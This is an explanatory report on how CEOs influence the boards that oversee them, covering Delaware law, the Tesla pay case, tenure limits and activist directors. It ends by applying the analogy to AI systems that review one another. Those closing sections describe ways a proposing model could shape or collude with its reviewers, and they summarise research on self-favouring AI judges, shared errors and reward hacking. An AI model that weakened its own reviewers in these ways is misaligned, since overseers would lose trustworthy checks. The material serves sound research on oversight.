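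Of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed a policy in 2025 on combining the posts of CEO and chair, 79% said the board could combine or separate them as circumstances required, 15% said they should be separate and 5% said they should be combined.

Shareholders can propose separating the two roles, but their proposals rarely pass. Average support was mostly in the low-30% range between 2020 and 2025. Two proposals passed in 2020, one in 2021 and none from 2022 through 2025. Two individual investors, John Chevedden and Kenneth Steiner, filed many of the proposals.

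Chen and Ma describe how Bank of America's shareholders passed a binding rule in April 2009 to separate the posts of CEO and chair. Kenneth Lewis lost the chair and was in effect forced out as CEO by the end of the year. But the largest investors seldom support such proposals. Vanguard generally recommends voting against them unless it has significant concerns about the board, and BlackRock usually leaves the decision to the directors. Both accept a strong lead independent director as an alternative to an independent chair.

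## Which rules limit a CEO's influence over the board, and do they work?

Appointing someone other than the CEO as chair changes who runs board meetings but keeps the same directors, and on average it has made little difference to company performance. The 2002 stock exchange rules removed CEOs from nominating committees, yet boards still fill up with directors who joined during the CEO's tenure.

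Under other rules, courts can examine a director's ties to the CEO, time limits can remove long-serving directors, shareholders can vote directors out or elect their own candidates, and an outside body can choose directors. Most of the evidence on these rules concerns independence, length of service or votes, not co-option itself.

### Legal tests of independence

Delaware courts normally leave a CEO's pay to the board. They review it more closely if the directors who approved it were not independent of the CEO, or if the CEO controls the company as a dominant shareholder would. The defendants may then have to prove that the pay was "entirely fair", both in how the board set it and in its amount. When judging whether directors were independent, the courts can consider friendships and shared investments that the stock exchanges' definition ignores.

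Delaware law gives much less weight to how a director got the seat. Under section 144 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director's nomination or election by someone with a personal interest in a deal is not "of itself" evidence against that director. A shareholder who sues over a CEO's pay therefore needs evidence of some tie beyond the CEO having proposed the directors who approved it. This is partly sensible, because a court has to judge particular people, and even if co-opted boards pay about 25% more on average, that reveals little about any one director. But the rule also means that co-option alone has no legal consequences.

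#### The Tesla pay case

In early 2018, Tesla's board approved a pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion for its CEO, Elon Musk. Musk could earn up to 12 sets of options, each on 1% of Tesla's shares. He would get one set each time the company's market value rose by $50 billion and it met a target for revenue or profit. The plan was about 250 times as large as the median plan at comparable companies. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law. After a trial, the head of that court ruled for Tornetta in *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024).

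Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla but was its CEO, chair and founder. The judge concluded that Musk controlled this decision, mainly because of the other directors' ties to him and how they behaved. The table omits one director who left before the vote.

| Director | Main tie to Musk | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimbal Musk | Brother | Not independent |
| Antonio Gracias | Over $1 billion in Musk's companies; family vacations together | Not independent |
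| James Murdoch | Longtime friend; family vacations together | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | At least $75 million in Musk's other companies | Beholden in this decision |
| Robyn Denholm | "Life-changing" pay as a Tesla director | Beholden in this decision |
| Brad Buss | Director's pay made up much of his wealth | Beholden in this decision |
| Linda Johnson Rice | None | No compromising ties |

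Musk, Kimbal Musk and Gracias had recruited Murdoch to the board during one of those vacations. That is about as directly as a CEO can influence an appointment, but McCormick based the finding about Murdoch on the friendship, not the recruitment.

The dates when directors joined would have been an incomplete guide to Musk's influence over Tesla's board. He became chair in 2004 but CEO only in 2008, so directors who joined between those dates would not count as co-opted, although he already led the board.

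The directors' conduct was more damaging than their ties. Musk proposed the size of the plan and was the only person who reduced it, which he described as "me negotiating against myself." He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings where directors discussed the plan. Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, testified that "we were not on different sides of things." The committee never made a standard comparison with pay at similar companies.

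The board also did not ask whether it needed to pay Musk at all. He owned 21.9% of the shares, so he already stood to gain over $10 billion each time Tesla's value rose by $50 billion, and he had no plans to leave. McCormick argued that even independent directors may defer to a "Superstar CEO" whom they consider irreplaceable. This resembles Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, except that Tesla's board hardly bargained. The defendants replied that shareholders had received all the growth the plan promised, but McCormick answered that the defendants had not shown that the plan caused it.

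Shareholders had approved the plan, but the vote did not help the defendants because the proxy statement wrongly described important directors as independent. The court canceled the whole plan. Tesla's shareholders approved it again, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s Tesla Compensation* describes, but the court refused to change its ruling and found the second proxy statement misleading too.

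In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay plan in full and awarded Tornetta's side $1 in damages. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (2025) explains that canceling a deal requires a court to put both sides back where they started. The court could not do that here, because Musk could not take back six years of work and shareholders could not return what they had gained from it. Cancellation would have left him unpaid for that work.

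The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the board had acted properly. According to O'Connell (2025), the court acknowledged that its justices had "varying views on the liability determination." Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* adds that the court did not address whether Musk was a controlling shareholder. The lower court's findings about the directors therefore stand, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed them.

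The case shows that a court may examine a board thoroughly and still change little. Tornetta sued in June 2018, and seven and a half years later Musk had the entire plan. By then Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a new package that could be worth up to $1 trillion, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk’s 2018 Tesla Incentive Package*.

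#### The 2025 amendments

Before the appeal ended, Delaware rewrote section 144, which made such a case harder to win. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the voting power and managerial authority over the company. Musk had 21.9%, so he would not have counted as controlling under the new rule.

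The Delaware Code now also presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has determined that the director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. A shareholder can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. If most directors have such a conflict, the board can still protect a deal if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves it. In the Tesla case, the four people with the clearest conflicts, including Musk, made up exactly half of the board. If only those four had conflicts, the votes of three of the other four might have been enough, provided they knew the relevant facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence.

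The courts have so far supported the new law. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway* in February 2026 (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, *New Day, New Rules*, 2026). In June, the Court of Chancery applied the presumption for the first time, in *Ayers v. Foley*. That case concerned a $50 million share grant to a company's founder and non-executive chairman, as well as the directors' own pay (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption*, 2026). The court dismissed some claims and let others proceed.

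The judge in *Ayers* held that the presumption applies broadly, not only to deals that rely on section 144. Directors' pay, service together on other boards, business relationships and small joint investments in sports teams were not enough to overcome it (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*). Gracias's billion-dollar investments and family vacations might still be enough, but a director's ordinary working relationship with the CEO almost certainly isn't.

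Micheletti and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, welcome the changes because they make outcomes more predictable and lawsuits less common. But shareholders now need stronger facts at the start of a case and have fewer ways to find them, because the same legislation narrowed their access to company records. They can still get board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, but to get emails they must prove a "compelling need" with clear and convincing evidence. Emails and testimony provided much of the evidence about how Tesla's board behaved.

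The presumption also gives the stock exchanges' definition of independence more weight than the research supports. Coles and colleagues disagree with Guo and Masulis on whether directors who meet that definition monitor any better.

### Time limits

A director who has worked beside the same executives for many years may find it hard to challenge them. Britain's corporate governance code therefore expects a board to explain why it still considers a director independent after nine years. This is a "comply or explain" rule, so a company can keep the director if it gives its reasons. *Zombie Board*, by Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary, describes similar limits elsewhere, usually nine to 12 years.

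The current UK Corporate Governance Code is stricter about the chair, who should be independent when appointed and should normally leave within nine years of first joining the board. The CEO should not also be chair, or become chair later except in unusual cases. That rules out most cases of "passing the baton", in which a departing CEO stays on as chair for a time after a successor takes over. Boards therefore lose a way to test new CEOs, but a new CEO may find it easier to correct a predecessor's mistakes.

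#### How long is too long?

Huang and Hilary studied 2,222 American companies between 1998 and 2010. Company value rose with the average tenure of outside directors up to about 10 years, then fell. They suggest that directors first learn about the company and later become too comfortable with its management. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and CEO pay followed the same pattern. Long average tenure did more harm when the CEO was long-serving, chaired the board or had founded the company.

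The effects were small. An increase in average tenure from 5 to 7 years was associated with a rise in value of 2.7% of a standard deviation, and a decrease from 13 to 11 years with a rise of 1.3% of a standard deviation. Share prices reacted more strongly to directors' sudden deaths, rising by an average of 1% when the death brought average tenure closer to the best level and falling by an average of 1.4% when it moved tenure further away.

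These results don't support a strict nine-year limit. If every director left after exactly nine years and departures were evenly spread, average tenure would be only about 4.5 years, less than half the apparent best level. On a curve that fits the two estimates, value would be about 5% of a standard deviation below its peak, which is a small loss. An average tenure of 10 years would require a limit of about 20 years.

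#### Faster replacement and co-option

Time limits also raise co-option while the same CEO stays, because every replacement joins under that CEO. The table compares a strict nine-year limit with the recent pace at S&P 500 companies, where about 7% of seats get a new independent director each year. For the 7% pace, it assumes that new directors are as likely to leave as old ones. It excludes the CEO's seat.

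| CEO's years in office | Co-option at the 7% pace | Co-option under a strict nine-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 6 | 35% | 67% |
| 9 | 48% | 100% |

Once a CEO has served nine years, a strict nine-year limit on director tenure would have removed every director who predates the CEO, including the independent ones whom Coles and colleagues consider the effective monitors. The limit would force out a director who joined just before the CEO, even though that director is probably a better monitor by then than one who joined only a year earlier.

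Whether limiting directors' time on the board helps depends on why they are lenient. If they are lenient because of long familiarity, new directors should be stricter. If they are lenient because they owe the CEO their seats, replacing them faster makes the problem worse. Limiting the CEO's own time in office would avoid this conflict, since a new CEO resets co-option to 0, but the company might lose a good CEO.

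### Votes on directors

Directors who want to keep their seats have some reason to avoid displeasing shareholders, but usually not much, because shareholders rarely vote anyone out.

The timing of director elections seems to matter. Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Do Director Elections Matter?*, found that CEO firing responded more strongly to poor performance when a board's directors were closer to their next election. A company with a staggered board could therefore strengthen monitoring by making every director stand each year. But it would also give up a defense against takeovers, and directors who face annual votes may react too quickly to one bad year.

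#### Do shareholders reward directors for firing a CEO?

In *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) found that shareholders gave less support to directors who had taken part in a forced CEO exit, although shareholders who want strict boards should support directors who remove a failing CEO. The study used votes on these directors at other companies where they held board seats, which reduced the risk of measuring shareholders' anger at the troubled company itself.

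The share of votes withheld from these directors rose by 1.20 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The increase was about half as large as the one after a bankruptcy, and larger than those after corrected accounts or shareholder lawsuits. Sudden deaths of CEOs had no such effect, so the extra work of finding a new CEO doesn't seem to explain the increase.

Shareholders penalized directors for firing a CEO when the firing suggested that the board had failed, for example because it had monitored the CEO poorly or had no successor ready. But von Meyerinck and colleagues found no type of firing that clearly increased shareholders' support for a director.

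They also compared companies that fired their CEO with similar companies that had the same estimated likelihood of doing so but did not. Directors of the companies that fired their CEO still lost more votes at other companies. This gives a director at a struggling company a reason to keep quiet, since a firing draws attention to the board's earlier mistakes. The two groups of companies may differ in ways the comparison missed, although the result held after adjusting for how negative the press coverage was.

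The two studies are compatible if an approaching election encourages boards to act early and shareholders punish boards that act late. Neither compares co-opted directors with others, so it is unclear whether elections offset any loyalty co-opted directors have to the CEO.

### Directors placed by activist investors

Activist investors buy a stake in a company and press for changes, often including seats on its board. The directors they put there usually count as co-opted but don't owe their seats to the CEO.

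Directors nominated by activists are useful for testing why co-option matters. *Activist-appointed Directors* (2021) compared independent directors nominated by activists with those nominated by the existing board, across 20,194 appointments between 2006 and 2015. Both groups joined under a sitting CEO, so the comparison is mainly about who chose them. The activists' directors made up only 3.5% of the total and were less likely to have social ties to the CEO.

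In the three years after an activist's nominee joined the board, the company's market value relative to its assets was 6.8% higher than when the same company had no new independent directors. Directors nominated by the board brought no significant gain. At companies where at least one independent director already had social ties to the CEO, appointing another board nominee was associated with a fall in value, while appointing an activist's nominee was associated with a rise.

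Activists may pick companies that are about to recover, so *Activist-appointed Directors* matched 252 companies that appointed an activist's nominee with similar ones that appointed only the board's nominees. Value rose more in the first group for up to two years. It also rose more than at companies where activists campaigned without winning a seat. These comparisons can't account for everything activists know about their targets, but they suggest that who selects a director matters more than when the director joined.

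#### Better monitoring or a new CEO?

The gain may come more from replacing the sitting CEO than from monitoring them. Keusch (2019), in *Activists’ CEOs*, found that 41% of 1,584 companies targeted by activist hedge funds changed their CEO within two years. At the usual rate of 10% to 15% a year, between 19% and 28% would have changed their CEO in that time. Companies that resisted the activists were more likely to change their CEO, which counts against the idea that these boards were about to do so anyway.

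Activists helped choose the successor in about a quarter of the CEO changes, nearly always through a board seat. Share prices rose about 2.1% when those companies announced the new CEO, significantly more than when activists had no part in the choice. But when the board had no CEO to hire, activists' seats were not associated with better share returns over the next five years.

Keusch's finding fits poorly with the gains in *Activist-appointed Directors*, although the two studies measured success differently and covered different companies. If Keusch is right, putting an outsider on the board does little unless it leads to a new CEO. Once the CEO is replaced, the activist's director would no longer count as co-opted, having joined the board before the new CEO took over.

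#### How activists get their seats now

More recently, Corbatera, who runs a data company, counted 1,048 board appointments linked to activist campaigns in the United States from 2015 to mid-2026 in *Boardroom Catalysts*. About 87% came from settlements with the company and 13% from shareholder votes. In 27% of cases, the new director was a principal of the activist firm.

Settlements save both sides the cost of a proxy fight, but they give the existing board a say in who joins. Some directors who join this way are candidates both sides agreed on, and companies don't always reveal who proposed them. An activist's director may therefore be less of an outsider than the term suggests. But boards usually settle because they might lose a vote, so contested elections probably influence more boards than the few that hold them.

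The main drawback is that activists have their own interests. Those in the 2006–2015 data held an average of 10.6% of the company at the start of their campaigns, and some sold their stakes within a few years. *Activist-appointed Directors* cites conflicting evidence on long-run company value. One study found that value was still improving five years after activists intervened, and another found that it rose less than at similar companies activists had not targeted.

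### Selection by an outside body

A company can also let people who neither run it nor profit from its shares choose directors. Under the Delaware Code, a company's charter can give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. Only the holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without giving a reason.

At the AI company Anthropic, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Fortune described this arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), based on the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

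Directors elected this way owe their seats to the trustees, so they should have less reason to be lenient with the CEO out of reciprocity or self-interest. The arrangement does less to prevent leniency that comes from trust or friendship formed after a director joins. It also doesn't limit the founders' other powers. The seven co-founders, including the CEO, Dario Amodei, hold a single share through a company, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of the trust's directors. They keep that control until the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

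The directors' independence also depends on who chooses the trustees. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that its board had selected the first trustees and that trustees would elect their successors. So the board chose the first members of the body that would later choose most of the board. Later trustees should depend less on the company, but trustees may look for people like themselves, as directors often do.

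Public shareholders give up almost all control under this arrangement, so they can't vote out trustees who choose badly. Trustees without shares also have less reason to protect the share price, which may be the intention if they are supposed to put other goals ahead of profit.

Nobody yet knows how well the trust works. The important test would be a serious disagreement in which the trustees had to replace directors the CEO wanted to keep, or the directors they appointed had to overrule the CEO. It is also unclear how easily others could amend the trust's powers during such a dispute. The usual measures will be of limited help, because a board that puts safety ahead of profit might rightly keep a CEO after poor returns or dismiss one after good ones.

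## What does this suggest for AI systems that influence their own reviewers?

Some AI systems divide work much as a company does, with one model proposing plans and other models or people approving or rejecting them. Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, described such a design in *The Open Agency Model* for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. AI models produce a range of plans, a varied group of critics helps choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan within a fixed budget and schedule. The design resembles the separation Fama and Jensen argued for, in which the people who run a company do not also approve and check its decisions.

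Using AI critics to review a proposer's work depends on critics that differ from each other and from the proposer. Drexler has argued that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to collude. But separate roles don't ensure diversity, because a developer could fill every role with copies of one model. And if the proposer helps choose or train its critics, they may come to resemble it.

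### How a proposer could shape its reviewers

| Channel | Example | Closest parallel on a board |
|---|---|---|
| Picking reviewers | The proposer selects which models check its plans | The CEO suggests candidates |
| Writing training data | Reviewers learn from plans and critiques that the proposer wrote | New directors learn the business from the CEO |
| Writing grading rules | The proposer drafts the reviewers' checklist | The CEO sets the agenda as chair |
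| Labeling examples | The proposer marks old plans as good or bad, and reviewers learn from the marks | The CEO tells new directors which past decisions were right |
| Shared ancestry | Proposer and reviewers are versions of one base model | Directors have the same background as the CEO |

AI models already play a part in evaluating themselves and related models. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who noted that Anthropic had used that model to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it because time was short. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators of a later Anthropic model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Neither case shows that the model distorted its evaluation.

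### Which reasons for leniency carry over?

The selection effect in co-opted boards applies almost unchanged to AI reviewers. Suppose a developer tries out ten reviewers on the proposer's plans and keeps the three that agree with it most. If some of the plans contain mistakes, those three are likely to be the ones that miss the mistakes. This can happen even if nobody wants lenient reviewers, as long as the developer treats disagreement with a strong proposer as a sign of a bad reviewer.

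Gratitude and career interest are harder to apply to AI reviewers. A director knows who helped them get appointed and can lose a well-paid seat, whereas a reviewing model usually has no information about who chose it and isn't paid. Training could still produce something that looks like career interest. If developers retrain or replace reviewers that reject many plans, the resulting reviewers will approve more, even though none of them is trying to keep its position.

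Earned trust mainly affects the people in charge. When a proposer has been right for months, its developer has less reason to pay for careful checks, just as a board has less reason to investigate a CEO with an excellent record.

Shared training is another cause of agreement, and it requires no motive. If neither the proposer nor the reviewer learned that two drugs interact dangerously, the reviewer will approve a plan that combines them, however strict its instructions are.

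Co-option falls to 0 when a new CEO takes over, but replacing an AI proposer with its next version may change little if the new version learned from similar data or from its predecessor's output.

### Do AI judges favor their own work?

Most of the evidence comes from AI "judges", models that score answers or choose the better of two. Judging answers is simpler than reviewing a plan for a factory, but researchers can often check whether the judge was right.

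Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a test. Twelve models judged their own work and each other's. The researchers compared how often each model passed its own failed work with how often it passed failed work from unrelated models.

On the coding tasks, eight of the twelve judges were significantly more lenient toward their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as other models' failures, and GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge. Its ratio could only reach 20 because it wrongly passed at most 5% of other models' failures. On simpler tasks, such as writing without commas, the difference was significant for only two judges.

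An AI judge might miss a mistake in its own answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because it favors its own work. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favors its own work, its support for the answer should fall after the swap. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On a test of general knowledge, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better answer, only 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

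So true self-preference exists but is much smaller than it first appeared. This should only partly reassure developers, because the judges still backed wrong answers. Even with no bias toward its own work, a copy of the proposer would be a poor reviewer on the questions the proposer gets wrong.

Some newer models show little bias toward work from their own company's models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models rated transcripts after learning that Claude had written them. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed more favoritism. This test measures how models react to a label, so it could miss a preference for a familiar style. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study of coding agents, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate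 code from their own companies more favorably.

Writing the test doesn't always help a model either. When *PolicyLLM* (2026) tested models on questions they had written themselves, GPT-4o's score rose by 7% but Claude's fell by 15%.

### Model families and shared mistakes

A reviewer can be a different model from the proposer and still belong to the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge answers from all four, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to those of other families is an unreliable test of bias, because a judge from the family with the best answers would look biased even if it judged correctly. By that test, the Qwen judge appeared to favor its family by 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge not at all.

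Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Qwen's and Yi's answers each got 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. The average gap across the four families was 6.7 points.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Words in same-family answers were, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as words in answers from other families. Adjusting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. Familiarity could plausibly produce favoritism without loyalty, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

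Results elsewhere are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a bias toward the judge's own model family, even after accounting for quality with experts' ratings of nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found modest leniency in 7,489 decisions, too little to change which models looked safest. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no clear bias toward a judge's own family or toward models trained on its data. That study compared only two small models for coaching dental hygiene students, and no human expert graded the answers.

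#### Measuring shared mistakes

Similar models can also share mistakes across families. One way to measure this, called error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

*Error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose a proposer and a reviewer each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the reviewer would share 10% of the proposer's mistakes. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The reviewer then shares 55% of the proposer's mistakes, even though its accuracy is still 90%.

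Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer. They had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

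All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same. The strongest available reviewers may therefore be the most likely to make the same mistakes as a strong proposer.

Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

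*Effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors]*

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' mistakes are debatable.

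### Training one model on another's output

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the model that writes training data, or a related model, also judges the models trained on it. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

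Li and colleagues' score measures how much better a student does with the judge that wrote its training data. Suppose that judge gives the student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%. The average is 50%, so the first judge's figure is 20% above that average. They averaged this percentage over both students in a pair.

For one student model and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

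| Relation of the data-writing model to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it was not universal. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models.

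The judges recognized their own students' answers at only about chance level. A small program trained for the purpose identified the right student 82% of the time, so the answers did carry recognizable traces of the students' training. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges seem to have favored a familiar style without recognizing its source or intending to favor their students.

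The student's score was only 5.2% when it learned from the large model's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying whole answers. Labeling examples may therefore pass on less bias than writing them.

However, in these experiments the model under review had learned from the judge or a related model. The closest parallel to a co-opted board is a reviewer that learned from the proposer. Li and colleagues include that case in their definition but did not test it. Their explanation, a shared style, should apply in both directions, but the size of the effect could differ.

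Traits might also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced this effect but found it fragile. In their best result with the usual opening instructions, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 9% to 50%. When they left those instructions out of the test, the share was only about 13%. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

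This is weak evidence that a proposer could pass leniency to its reviewers through harmless-looking data, since a preference for wolves is very different from a tendency to approve bad plans.

### Two measures for AI reviewers

The measures below are original proposals adapted from the research on boards, not established metrics. The first corresponds to co-option:

*Reviewer co-option = reviewers that the proposer helped to choose or train ÷ all reviewers*

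Writing a reviewer's grading rules or labeling its training examples would count as helping to train it. Shared ancestry needs a separate figure because a reviewer can share ancestry with the proposer without having been influenced by it. Suppose a proposer labeled the training examples for two of five reviewers, a third has the same base model as the proposer, and the other two have no known connection to it. Reviewer co-option would be 0.4, and the share of reviewers with any known connection would be 0.6.

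Like its counterpart for boards, this measure describes how reviewers got their role and not how they behave. The second measure, modeled on the link between CEO firing and performance, covers behavior:

*Approval sensitivity = approval rate for sound proposals − approval rate for seriously flawed ones*

The overall approval rate can't replace it. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each see the same 100 proposals, of which 50 are sound, 30 have a subtle flaw and 20 have a serious one.

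| | Reviewer A approves | Reviewer B approves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sound proposals | 47 (94%) | 36 (72%) |
| 30 with a subtle flaw | 18 (60%) | 21 (70%) |
| 20 with a serious flaw | 5 (25%) | 13 (65%) |
| **All 100** | **70 (70%)** | **70 (70%)** |
| **Approval sensitivity** | **69 points** | **7 points** |

Both reviewers approve 70% of proposals, but B approves 13 with serious flaws and A only five. Suppose the proposer gets worse, so that 20 proposals are sound, 30 have a subtle flaw and 50 have a serious one. If each reviewer still approved each kind of proposal at the same rate, A would approve about 49% overall and B about 68%. A developer who watched only B's approval rate would hardly notice that the proposals had got worse.

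Subtracting one rate from the other also prevents a reviewer from scoring well by rejecting everything. A developer could test for favoritism by comparing a reviewer's sensitivity on the proposer's work and on equally flawed work by other models, much as Roytburg and colleagues did.

### What developers can test

Researchers who study boards can't appoint directors at random, so they have relied on natural experiments. An AI developer can run a randomized experiment. It could make ten copies of one reviewer, then train five, chosen at random, on examples labeled by the proposer and the other five on the same examples labeled by people. If the first five then approved more flawed plans, the proposer's labels would be the likely cause. Assigning plans to reviewers at random in everyday use would also stop the proposer from picking lenient reviewers.

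A developer can also freeze a reviewer, which means ending its training before the proposer's training begins. A frozen reviewer is like an independent director who joined the board before the CEO arrived. Freezing rules out any influence through the proposer's data, labels or grading rules, but the two models may still share an ancestor. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that a judge can favor a later model that learned from the judge's own output. A reviewer's age alone therefore doesn't establish that it is independent, just as a joining date alone doesn't establish that a director is.

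Finally, developers can plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds, whereas finance researchers rarely know what a board should have noticed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of varying severity into research papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while two reviewers built on freely available models caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

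Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. Kohli found that a panel adds little, but Kohli's judges took a majority vote, whereas Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it. Letting any single reviewer block a plan makes better use of reviewers who catch different errors, but it also lets any reviewer's false alarm block a plan, and Litvak did not measure false alarms.

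False alarms can be a serious problem. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model that received large batches of papers found only 2.8% of the planted errors and reported others that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel".

Planted errors also differ from real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that unnatural wording may make them easier to spot. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions of something important. A test made up only of inserted mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are.

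### The cost of independent reviewers

A frozen reviewer can become outdated as the proposer improves. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), agents learned tasks such as online shopping with the help of a critic. On the shopping task, agents with a frozen critic did well early on but later fell behind those whose critic kept learning. The researchers attribute this to later mistakes being subtler, so that the old critic's advice no longer fitted them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot study by Wu and colleagues in which updating the model that scored the robot's attempts raised success rates by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with leaving it unchanged.

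Updating a reviewer alongside the proposer doesn't necessarily make it worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that adapted to the model it was scoring improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on a separate test of judging ability. But that test did not measure whether the judge had become more lenient toward that model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that two models that adapt to each other without an outside check can settle on shared shortcuts.

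An unrelated reviewer can also be a weaker one, and a weak reviewer may miss most of the proposer's mistakes even if it shares few of them. But in *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge from the same model family as the first corrected only a fraction of the first judge's bias-related errors. The best judge from outside the family depended on the type of bias.

A developer could run a frozen reviewer alongside an updated one and have people examine the plans on which they disagree. If the updated reviewer approves more, it may be assessing the newer plans more accurately, or it may have become lenient. Planting errors in the newer kind of plan would help show which, though the developer would have to pay for two reviewers and for people who can still judge the work.
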